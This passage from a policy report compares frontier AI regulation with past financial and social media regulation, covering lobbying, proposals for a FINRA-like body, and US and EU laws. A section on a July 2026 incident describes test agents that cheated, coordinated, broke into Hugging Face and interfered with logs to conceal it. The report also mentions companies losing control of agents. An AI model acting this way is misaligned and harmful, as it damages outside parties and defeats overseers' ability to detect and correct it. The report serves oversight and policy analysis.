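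System cards add the kind of detail that Facebook never volunteered. Critics could complain about how Anthropic dealt with models recognizing that they were being tested because Anthropic had published the figures. The company still chooses the tests and decides what to report, and a model it never releases may not get a card.

Staff at AI companies have also been unusually willing to voice concerns publicly. In September 2026 Anthropic's alignment lead wrote on X, in a post quoted by Mills, that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". By contrast, the public learned of Facebook's research on teenage girls only through a leak. Employees can be wrong about their company, or be losing an internal argument, so their warnings are most useful as a guide to where an agency should look.

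SB 53 protects certain employees who report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. Large developers must also let them raise concerns anonymously. CalMatters' summary does not list journalists among the protected recipients, so the people who spoke to Axios could not count on this law. An official who receives a warning may still lack the power to test the model, so stronger inspection powers would make these protections more useful.

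### Guaranteed access for researchers and auditors

Luca Belli, who co-founded a team at Twitter that studied the ethics of its algorithms, saw social media companies give researchers access and later withdraw it. In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, Belli (2026) argues that AI companies are now asking for the same trust. Belli wants independent audits and objects that California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act depend mainly on companies assessing themselves. This is a fair description of SB 53, but it understates the outside scrutiny in the AI Act, because the European Commission can now test models itself, although developers still do most of the assessment.

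*Generative AI Regulation Can Learn from Social Media Regulation*, a position paper from ICML 2025, a machine learning conference, also recommends access for researchers. It recommends transparency, oversight boards and public input too, mainly to deal with political bias and suspicions of it. It also recommends that companies invest in safety staff and take a more global view. Myanmar's experience with Facebook supports that advice.

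These proposals are best suited to studying the everyday effects of chatbots. A researcher who wants to know whether chatbots worsen teenage depression or mislead voters needs to see how people use them. That is harder than studying a social media feed because, as Belli notes, only the user and the company can see a conversation. The records are also more sensitive than the data Kogan took from Facebook, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages. A law could let approved researchers run their analyses on the company's computers and take away only the totals. This would protect privacy fairly well, though the company would still control the computers.

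Findings about dangerous abilities need to be shared with far fewer people. If an evaluator finds that a model can help build a weapon, hostile governments would want to steal that finding, and the Council on Foreign Relations warns that a body with early access to every developer's models would be a prime target for spies. A few evaluators with security clearance could examine internal models and publish only their general conclusions. The public would have to take more on trust, but less than when only the company has examined the model.

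Belli compares audits with European food law, which defines what is safe and has public inspectors take samples. Defining safety is harder for AI, because evaluators have no equivalent of the food inspectors' list of bacteria to count. Sampling would be easier to copy. An agency could choose which model to examine and when, including one the company had no plans to release, instead of testing whatever the company offered.

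New York may provide an early trial. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the state announced a research centre that will examine whether AI systems are secure and whether they can produce dangerous results. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the centre will have $55 million in funding. How much it learns will depend largely on whether developers have to let it test their unreleased models.

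## Who asks for AI rules and who would write them

Legislators will decide whether AI developers must let outsiders test their unreleased models, and the industry spends heavily to influence legislators. Some of that money is spent opposing regulation, as most of the financial industry's was before 2008. But several AI developers, and many of their staff, are asking for binding rules.

### Lobbying before the financial crisis

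*A Fistful of Dollars* (Igan, Mishra and Tressel, 2011) compared American lenders' lobbying with their mortgage lending from 2000 to 2007. Lenders that lobbied more on mortgage issues made larger loans relative to borrowers' incomes. Their lending grew faster, as did the share of it they packaged into securities. In 2008, more borrowers were behind on their payments in the areas where these lenders had expanded fastest.

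This doesn't prove that lobbying led to bad loans, because lenders that already specialise in risky mortgages have the most to lose from a law against them and so have more reason to lobby. Igan and colleagues cite newspaper reports that two such lenders, Ameriquest and Countrywide, spent millions of dollars between 2002 and 2006 to defeat laws against predatory lending. The pattern held when the economists used lobbying on unrelated issues as a check, so it probably wasn't just that politically active firms took more risks.

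When the government announced its bailout, shares in lenders that had lobbied rose more than the market's general movement would predict, and these lenders were more likely to be rescued. They may have taken more risk because they expected help, or they may have been weaker and needed it more. Either way, the firms that lobbied hardest on mortgage rules tended to be those whose lending most needed oversight.

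### What AI companies spend

Nobody can do a similar study of frontier AI yet, because there are only a handful of developers and no measure of harm as clear as an overdue loan. Lobbying spending is public, however. Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each. These totals cover all issues, so Meta's includes lobbying on privacy and child safety.

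Campaign donations are a better guide to what donors want. Leading the Future, a political fund that favours a single, light national standard, raised $125 million in 2025. Its large donors included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

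The fund opposing stricter rules was much richer, but the AI industry was divided. Swaps dealers showed no comparable split when Born asked her questions in 1998.

### Why developers ask for rules

By July 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a plan for outside testing of frontier models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares the plans. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power from its first day to block a model's release. Sam Altman of OpenAI prefers a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies and could deny them access to frontier models if they broke its standards. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants an industry-funded body under federal supervision.

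A cynic would say they want protection from competitors. Large developers already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that certification requires. If certification cost $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04 percent of it, while one with $500 million would spend 4 percent. All three plans focus on the most capable models, which spares most start-ups, but the full cost would fall on a challenger just as it caught up, and on a developer that gives its best model away and earns little from it.

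Self-interest doesn't explain everything, though. The agency Amodei proposed could block Anthropic's own products. Many of the employees who wanted their companies to stop training new models own shares, so they would probably have lost money if the companies had stopped. Anthropic also endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025, even though it would not get a federal law in exchange.

The companies were less enthusiastic when the government intervened. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, which suspended its two newest models in response, and OpenAI changed its next model at the government's request. Both companies called the measures excessive. They may support regulation only in theory, or they may want published rules instead of sudden orders.

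A company can also safely support a requirement that nobody can enforce yet. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the most important parts of OpenAI's proposed federal framework, including its severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, rely on methods that do not exist.

Industries have asked for rules before. The investment banks joined the SEC's voluntary programme in 2004 partly because Europe was threatening something worse, and Mark Zuckerberg called for new internet rules in 2019. The AI industry's requests are unusual in how early they came and how much power some of them would give the government. Concern about safety and commercial self-interest are probably both behind them, sometimes in the same person. A legislator doesn't have to separate these motives to ask who would set the thresholds and whether the rule would ever stop a large developer from doing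 something profitable.

### A standards body paid for by the industry

FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American brokers, gets its money from the firms it oversees. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, says he proposed a similar body for AI in April 2026 and that Google adopted the structure in June. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, set out a fuller version in July:

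- The body chooses a set of tests and a passing level that makes a model "frontier-class". It updates both regularly.
- Developers of such models submit them up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first.
- Once the tests have proved reliable, a model has to pass them before its developer can release it in the United States.
- If the danger becomes serious enough, the body can coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

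Defining the frontier by what a model can do avoids some problems of a compute threshold, since a small model with dangerous abilities would count as frontier. The board would include independent experts, and the body would eventually write secret tests so developers couldn't train models to pass them. But the reviews would come before release, so a company could avoid them by using its best model only internally.

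The plan was popular with people who rarely agree. Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed it, and Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful, according to Fortune (2026). They may support it because it is a good plan, but it also requires very little of them at first. Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a version for the administration, in which the new regulator would report to the SEC. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that it was meant to satisfy both Wall Street firms worried about AI-assisted hacking and developers tired of unpredictable interventions. In July the White House chief of staff was reviewing the proposal, but Trump had not yet seen it. It was unclear who would pay for the regulator, what it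 would test, or what a securities agency would contribute.

Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, draws a different lesson from finance. He argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us...* (2026) that self-regulation can be a small part of public oversight but can't replace it. FINRA enforces securities laws that Congress passed, under SEC supervision. A FINRA for AI would have no such laws to enforce unless Congress wrote them. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, doubts that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with the SEC supervising it.

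The small number of frontier developers is another weakness. FINRA has more than 3,200 member firms, so it can usually displease one without much risk. If five companies paid equal shares of an AI body's budget, any one of them could cut it by a fifth by leaving during the voluntary stage. A compulsory fee would solve this problem but not what the Council on Foreign Relations calls "composition drift", in which public members outnumber industry members on a board but gradually acquire industry interests of their own.

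The voluntary stage could also last much longer than Hassabis expects. Congress authorised self-regulatory bodies for a large group of brokers in 1938, but did not generally require brokers to join one until 1983.

### Whether the Constitution allows it

Supporters of private examiners argue that they can move faster than an agency and pay better salaries. Kevin Frazier, a law professor in Texas, takes this argument seriously but thinks it is incomplete. In the abstract on Legal Theory Blog (*Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026), he warns that audited self-regulation has failed repeatedly and that its supporters may underestimate the constitutional barriers.

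One barrier is that a private body generally can't have the final say in enforcing federal law. In 2024 a federal appeals court objected that FINRA could expel a broker before the SEC reviewed the merits of the case. FINRA changed its rules, and in April 2026 a lower court rejected a broader challenge to FINRA. Joseph Hoefer, who works for a lobbying firm, concludes in the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) that an AI body could test models and recommend action, but a federal agency should be able to rewrite the body's rules and review serious penalties before they take effect.

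Some critics think even that wouldn't be enough. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objects that FINRA exercises government power although none of its officials were appointed as the Constitution requires, and it sees the same problem in a version of FINRA for AI.

Agency review also uses up some of the time that a private body was supposed to save. If the private examiners fail a model after 30 days and the agency takes six months to confirm their decision, lawmakers have to decide whether the company can release the model before then. Allowing the release would make the test almost pointless, while blocking it would give the private body the power that worried the appeals court. The agency could avoid much of this by having its own experts follow the tests from the start, but then it would need many of the people it had hoped not to hire.

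In finance, the SEC gradually took more control of the self-regulatory bodies' rules and decisions, according to the Cato Institute (2026), which accepts that some of this was justified because these bodies can fine firms or shut them out of the market. This history suggests that a FINRA for AI might eventually become a government regulator anyway.

### What Washington has done

Congress has spent much of its effort on AI deciding whether states may regulate it.

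| Date | Step | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Senate considers a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | Senators remove it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | Supporters try to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill | Congress leaves it out |
| December 2025 | Trump orders officials to challenge state AI laws | State frontier laws remain in force |
| June 2026 | Trump creates federal reviews of new frontier models | Reviews are voluntary |
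| June 2026 | Commerce Department uses export controls against Anthropic | Department lifts them within weeks |
| June 2026 | House members publish the draft Great American AI Act | Not law |
| July 2026 | House members introduce the FRONTIER Act | Not law |

In the December 2025 order, the president told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so SB 53 took effect in California the next month as planned.

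The export controls showed that the executive branch could act within weeks when it wanted to. But Congress created the export-control power to regulate what leaves the country, not to decide which models are safe, and officials ended the restrictions through private negotiations. Brookings calls the power a "kill switch" and warns that, unless Congress limits it, officials could ignore a new AI law and keep using export controls.

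Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a safety framework that also covers internal use of their models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that violations could cost up to $1 million a day. A year of non-compliance could therefore cost up to $365 million, compared with New York's maximum of $3 million for a repeated violation.

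On 23 July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) with Trahan and four other cosponsors. It would require model cards, incident reports and independent audits, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The text published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) defines catastrophic risk to include risks from developing, storing or using a model, so the bill would cover models that a company never releases. One supporter quoted by Capitol Releases hoped outside evaluation would replace the executive branch's "scrambles" and show officials what companies do internally.

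The July break-in at Hugging Face gave the FRONTIER Act some urgency. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on keeping models contained and to have the committee take up the bill in September. On 16 September, Lori Trahan and Don Beyer led members of both parties in pressing House leaders to act, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). As of 17 September, no AI bill had reached the House floor, although committees had approved 11 over the summer, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

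At the start of December 2026, Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier models. The law firm Steptoe (2026) includes only one enacted law in its selective list of AI bills, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. That act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI.

States have gone further. Illinois will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, and California will approve and oversee organisations that check AI risks. Still, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state proposals failed, and the modest ones that became law mostly resemble what companies were already doing.

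### The quarrel over state laws

The Great American AI Act would have stopped states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, though they could still have regulated how people use them. It would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with similar federal duties, which state attorneys general could enforce.

So states would have kept much of what they had but lost the power to go beyond it. Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the bill would turn today's minimum into a maximum. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its pre-emption broad enough to make the bill harmful overall.

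Three years is a long time at AI's recent pace. The length of task that models can handle would grow about 35-fold in that time if it doubled every seven months, and about 500-fold if it doubled every four. Still, the time limit was a safeguard. Pre-emption would have ended unless Congress renewed it, so the industry would have had to persuade Congress again. The overrides of state gambling law for swaps and of state mortgage rules for national banks had no end date.

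Supporters of a single national AI law say experience with other digital technologies supports their position. Londono (2026) makes this case in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* while assessing a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, and calls a patchwork of state rules "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". Colorado, for example, passed a broad AI law in 2024 and rewrote it in 2026, and companies had to follow each change. But much of Colorado's law concerned how companies use AI in decisions such as hiring, so a federal law limited to model development would have left a good deal of the patchwork in place.

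ITIF's *Will AI Regulation “Avoid Past Mistakes” or Just Make Different Ones?* goes further and rejects the idea that Congress should have regulated social media early. It argues that legislators twenty years ago could hardly have known what to require, since people still disagree about whether platforms should remove more posts or fewer. Even when most people share a goal, such as privacy, they disagree about how to reach it. ITIF also cites the 2018 law against online sex trafficking as a rule that hurt people it was meant to help.

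This is a strong argument against early rules on what people may post, but a much weaker one against rules that would have let researchers study the platforms, because people who disagree about what a good platform looks like can still use the same data. ITIF's privacy example is also a problem for supporters of pre-emption. Congress has failed to pass a privacy law partly because it can't agree on whether to override the states. If it had blocked state privacy laws at the beginning and then failed to pass its own, Americans would have had neither state nor federal protection.

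Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, draw almost the opposite lesson from social media. Their term "regulatory debt" refers to the difficulty of governing new technologies with laws written for other industries and purposes. It is modelled on programmers' "technical debt", the shortcuts taken to finish a product on time that make every later change harder. Congress never dealt properly with data collection, cloud computing or the power of the big platforms, and AI companies now depend on all three. A law for a few frontier developers would therefore leave many of the problems untouched. Ramzanali and Lenhart want a new expert agency to cover all of these problems.

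The export controls used against Anthropic are an example of such a debt. But old laws don't always become a burden. The SEC was able to introduce trading pauses within five weeks because Congress had written its decades-old authority broadly enough. A new agency for data, competition and AI safety would also take years to create, and frontier models would keep improving in the meantime. Congress could pass a narrow frontier law first and add the rest later, as long as the narrow law didn't block the states from filling the gaps.

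### Public worry came early

In a 2025 Gallup survey, less than three years after ChatGPT's release, 80 percent of American adults said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. Lawfare cites this finding in arguing for a new regulator. In 2018, fourteen years after Facebook opened and just after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, the Pew Research Center found that 51 percent wanted more regulation of large technology companies. Pollsters seem to have rarely asked about swaps before 2008, when few people had heard of them.

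The two surveys asked different questions, so the gap between 80 and 51 percent means little. People can also easily tell a pollster that safety matters more than speed when they give up nothing by saying so. The timing is more informative, because Coffee argued that only a crisis makes the public angry enough to outweigh an industry's lobbying, yet most people wanted AI rules before any comparable disaster.

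This probably hasn't made the rules come much faster. SB 53 took effect just over three years after ChatGPT's release, which is quick compared with social media. But the EU proposed its AI Act before ChatGPT existed, and the Trump administration changed course in 2026 after new models' hacking abilities alarmed officials and banks. Popular bills also don't always get a vote. For example, the Kids Online Safety Act died in the House.

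Public opinion may have mattered more in stopping Congress from overriding the states. Senators had little to gain by voting for a ten-year ban on state AI laws when so many of their voters wanted safeguards, and an attempt to revive the ban in the defence bill also failed. But blocking a bill is much easier than passing one, and voters who want AI rules may disagree about who should write them.

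## Whether mistakes with frontier AI can be corrected afterwards

Late rules matter less if governments can repair the damage. In 2008, governments failed to prevent a panic but were still able to stop it. The Federal Reserve lent AIG $85 billion, the Treasury guaranteed money market funds, and governments in America and Europe put new capital into their banks. A court can likewise order a social media company to change its feed. None of this undid all the harm. American unemployment still reached 10 percent in 2009, and Facebook hired most of its Burmese speakers too late to help the Rohingya. But the financial system survived, and regulators got another chance to write better rules. Lindblom's defence of small steps depends on regulators usually getting that chance.

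### What a developer can take back

Most people use frontier models over the internet, and the model itself stays on computers the developer controls. The developer can retrain a model hosted this way, add a filter, or switch it off for everyone at once, as Anthropic did with its two newest models in June 2026. This makes hosted AI easier to correct than most products. A carmaker that discovers faulty brakes, for example, has to get thousands of cars back to a garage. Correcting hosted AI will become harder as hospitals and banks come to depend on particular models, because switching one off could then do harm too.

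Governments can also restrict the supply of advanced chips. This makes it harder to train the next model or run many copies of the current one, but it does little about a model already running on chips its owner has.

All these remedies weaken once somebody else has a copy of the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Some developers publish their models' weights, which has the benefit of letting anyone study the model, adapt it and keep their own data private. But the developer can't then withdraw the model or make people install a safer version, and users can retrain it to help with things it used to refuse. The same is true if the weights are stolen, and the developer may not know about the theft.

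| Mistake | Possible response | What the response leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A hosted model gives dangerous help | Patch or withdraw the model | Harm already done |
| A developer publishes a dangerous model's weights | Remove public copies, prosecute misuse | Private copies |
| A thief steals the weights | Prosecute, restrict the thief's access to chips | The thief's copy |
| Someone releases a pathogen made with a model's help | Quarantine, treatment, vaccines | Everyone infected before these work |
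| A model escapes its developer's control | Shut down the computers it is known to use | Copies nobody has found |

Covid-19 shows how slow even a very good response to a pathogen can be. The first fully tested vaccine won approval in record time, about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. By then the official death toll was about 1.5 million.

### When waiting pays

The best argument for delaying regulation comes from finance. A company that owns a building plot can build now or wait to see whether there is any demand. Waiting has value, called option value, because the company can still build later but can't easily undo what it has built. *The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, applies this to AI and argues that regulators can hold their authority in reserve until they know which problems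 need it.

Suppose a rule would cost a country $10 billion a year in lost benefits. There is a 20 percent chance that the technology is dangerous, in which case it does $30 billion of harm a year without the rule. After one year everybody will know. A government that acts now can repeal the rule then if the technology proves safe. One that waits can adopt the rule then if it proves dangerous. The expected costs over ten years are:

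| Situation | Act now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Harm stops once the rule begins | $28 billion | $24 billion |
| Harm, once begun, continues despite the rule | $28 billion | $60 billion |
| The same, but the government can never repeal the rule | $100 billion | $60 billion |

In the first case, waiting saves $10 billion but carries a one-in-five chance of $30 billion in harm, or $6 billion on average. In the second, the possible harm is $300 billion, and acting early is much cheaper. The chance of danger needed to justify acting now falls from one in three to about one in twenty.

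The last row is the strongest version of Rinehart's case. Rules can be irreversible too, and a permanent mistake in regulation may do more harm than it prevents. Even the prospect of a rule can do harm. Gans (2024) cites research in which patenting on medical implants fell by 35 percent after it became possible that product liability law would be extended. A government worried about this can still act early if it makes its rules easy to repeal or sets a date for reviewing them.

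Rinehart also points out that AI was never unregulated. The federal government alone had more than 500 relevant regulations, standards and other documents, as well as powers to protect consumers and recall products. But the option to regulate later is useful only if the regulator has the power to act on it. After 2000, the CFTC had no authority over most swaps, however long it waited.

Rinehart argues that detection matters more than prevention for risks to human survival. That makes sense for a hosted model, which the developer can switch off. It's much less convincing for a pathogen, since officials may detect it only after people fall sick. Detection also requires staff, data and access to models. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, therefore want governments to build that capacity now, although they too worry that early rules could stifle innovation or lock in bad designs. Their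 advice fits Rinehart's argument fairly well, because a government that waits to regulate needs a way to tell when it should act.

### A model of gradual adoption

The example treats the decision as a single choice, but a society can also adopt a technology one industry at a time. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each industry chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster, and some industries will then be unable to go back to the old one. They illustrate this with a school system that can't get rid of chatbots even after learning that they harm students.

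An industry should switch when

gain from switching now > chance of disaster now × chance of being stuck × lasting cost of being stuck

Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so more industries should switch to the new technology. In one illustration, the initial chance that a disaster will ever happen is 20 percent, and if one is going to happen, it takes 20 years on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance has fallen to about 8 percent. If a disaster did happen, half the industries using the new technology would be unable to stop using it, and the damage would be one to five times what an industry produces with it. If the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year and the old one by 2 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years.

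If the new technology improves by 3.8 percent a year, adoption should take almost 60 years. This is the model's most surprising result. It arises partly because a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Faster growth also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so a short delay now loses relatively little of it.

The result reverses when the damage is smaller than the benefits. Faster improvement is then a reason to adopt sooner, although Acemoglu and Lensman still recommend a gradual start. Whether to slow AI down therefore depends heavily on how its damage compares with its benefits, which the model can't be used to determine.

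The figures of 40 and 60 years assume that a coming disaster takes 20 years on average to appear, so they are not a timetable for AI. If it took two years on average, the same equations would give full adoption in about 11 to 13 years. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the danger equally fast however few industries use the technology. If people learn mainly from use, they learn less during a long delay. Faster adoption may also be better if rules can prevent misuse directly.

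The model gives a clear reason for some regulation, because a company that bears only part of the damage it causes adopts the technology too early. A tax on each industry could correct this if officials knew the potential damage in each. If they knew it only roughly, they could keep the technology out of the most dangerous uses until it had a longer safety record, and leave the rest alone. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) considers a regulator that doesn't know how companies learn about risks, and recommends a fixed tax on risky research with a firm limit on experiments, though somebody would still have to decide which experiments are risky.

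### Bank buffers for AI

After 2008, regulators made banks hold more capital, and more still when their assets were riskier. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes something similar for models that developers use internally. Riskier models would need more testing and tighter controls, according to three measures:

- **Effective Compute-at-Risk** estimates how much a misbehaving model could affect. It multiplies training compute by the model's autonomy and its reach, each on a scale from 0 to 1 relative to the industry's highest.
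- **Cumulative Red-Team Hours** counts the time experts have spent attacking the model to find its faults. An hour counts for less if the tester is less independent or has limited access.
- **Alignment Robustness Score** runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

Mehta's example is Model X, an internal research agent trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. Its autonomy is 0.70 and its reach 0.15, which gives a score of 3.15 × 10^25. But the company has only partly disclosed which tools the model can use, so the regulator uses the top of each plausible range, 0.85 and 0.25. The score rises to 6.4 × 10^25, above the strictest tier's threshold of 5 × 10^25.

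That tier requires 1,000 weighted hours of testing. Model X has had 1,680 hours, but they count for only 588:

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| Government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |

The robustness score is 0.62, below the required 0.75. The company therefore has to isolate the model more strictly, stop it from writing to software that other systems use, withhold it from new users and let independent testers examine it. All the weights and thresholds are illustrative.

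The plan's best feature is that it leaves a company worse off for keeping information secret. In the 1998 swaps debate, by contrast, anyone who wanted more regulation had to show that it was needed without having the data. The hours calculation would also give developers a reason to offer outsiders better access, because the government institute's 80 hours would count as 80 instead of 32 if it could examine the model's internals.

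The reach score is a serious weakness. A model in a secure test environment can affect almost nothing, so its score is close to zero until it gets out. Even with full autonomy, Model X would score 3 × 10^24 at a reach of 0.01, far below the strictest tier. Mehta would set a minimum reach for very capable models, but how well this works depends heavily on how high the minimum is. Measuring autonomy against the industry's most autonomous model is also odd. If a rival built a model twice as autonomous, Model X's score would halve and it would drop out of the strictest tier, even though it was exactly as dangerous as before.

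Mehta expects companies to game the measures, as banks did with risk weights. The latest Basel rules stop banks from using their own models to bring risk-weighted assets below 72.5 percent of the figure from the standard method. Mehta wants standard scoring tables and outside audits to limit gaming in AI.

But unlike testing, bank capital absorbs a loss whatever caused it. Another 412 weighted hours of testing would bring Model X up to the requirement, but even if that halved the chance of an accident, it would not make an accident less severe. Isolation and limits on use are closer to capital, because they can reduce the damage from a fault that nobody found. Insurance could pay for some losses, and spare hospital beds or a stock of vaccines would help with others. Mehta acknowledges that AI has no lender of last resort if the buffers fail, and that the measures could give false assurance.

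### Plans made before the emergency

Governments can also limit damage by deciding in advance who will do what. *Regulatory governance of the digital economy*, a 2026 working paper by Paech and Cohen for the OECD, draws lessons for digital regulation from the 2008 crisis and from digital finance. Paech contrasts the improvised handling of Bear Stearns and Lehman with the more orderly failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when officials could follow procedures they had already prepared. They moved its deposits to a temporary bank and found a buyer for most of the business in about two weeks.

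They also improvised. Over one weekend they decided to protect deposits far above the insured limit, and the Federal Reserve created a new lending programme. Borlini and Carletti (2026), in *Crisis Preparedness in the Era of Digital Banking*, count the failure among the events that have raised doubts about the rules written after 2008. Preparation seems to have helped them deal with the bank itself, but much less with the panic around it.

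A plan for an AI crisis would have to work faster than one for a banking crisis. Large banks must hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals, partly so that governments have time to coordinate. INSEAD Knowledge's *Managing Systemic Risks in Tech* suggests that a serious AI crisis would allow one day at most. It adds that banks can build their models from data on past crises, but hardly any such data exists for AI. Still, a government could decide now who may order a model to be taken offline, and how one developer should warn the others about a fault they may share. Hospitals that use AI could practise working without it.

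Paech thinks digital regulation is harder than financial regulation because governments don't share a goal. After 2008, supervisors could agree that they wanted stability, whereas the goals of digital policy, such as privacy, competition and free speech, conflict. This describes the disputes over social media well. It applies less to the worst risks from AI, since almost every government would like to prevent an engineered epidemic, though they may disagree about who should slow down to do so.

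### The July break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an incident involving OpenAI's agents gave governments a warning before any catastrophe. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents to test their hacking abilities in an environment that was meant to be isolated. METR's president told a Senate subcommittee that about 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The agents had found ways to cheat on the test, then spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs.

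The direct damage was small. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI then tightened its isolation and monitoring. In that sense people corrected the mistake quite well. But the agents' attempts to conceal what they had done are worrying, because people couldn't have corrected the mistake without knowing about it.

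Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning that "might be the last one we get". METR wants companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. An investigation could show whether training had encouraged the behaviour, and knowing that matters more for the next model than closing the particular hole the agents used.

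After LTCM nearly collapsed in 1998, Congress restrained the agency that had been asking about swaps, but this time the authorities asked more questions. The EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce them (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It questioned OpenAI about the break-in and Anthropic about a model that had gained access to three outside organisations, because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

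Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the July attack but that developers may not have to report future ones. The EU could still start asking questions at once because it had passed the Act before the emergency.

Washington relied mainly on hearings, letters and new bills, including one that would let the government shut down risky models. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had still not published it in September, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear before the Senate subcommittee.

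Two lawsuits also sought to change OpenAI's conduct. On 29 September a legal advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, asked a California court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the case meritless. On 16 November California sued the company, accusing it of misleading the public and creating a public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major developer had found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

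California wants up to $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the maximum would be $400,000. The court could count very differently, as New Mexico's 43 million violations by Meta show. California also wants OpenAI to surrender profits and change how it works, and an order to change would probably matter most.

Liu reports that Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor who testified at the Senate hearing, thinks existing law may cover such cases but expects a lot of confusing rulings. Ohm urged the senators to consider strict liability when agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure, so that a company would pay even if it had been careful. This would give developers a strong reason to prevent ordinary accidents. But it can't fully deter a company from risking a catastrophe that would cost more than the company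 is worth, because the company could not pay all the damages.

### The case for expecting reparable harm

Sceptics think catastrophes of this kind are a poor guide to policy. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" that AI will change society over decades, because organisations adopt new tools much more slowly than laboratories invent them. They want governments to focus on resilience, meaning the ability to limit damage and recover from it. They worry that drastic efforts to prevent catastrophe would concentrate power and make society more fragile.

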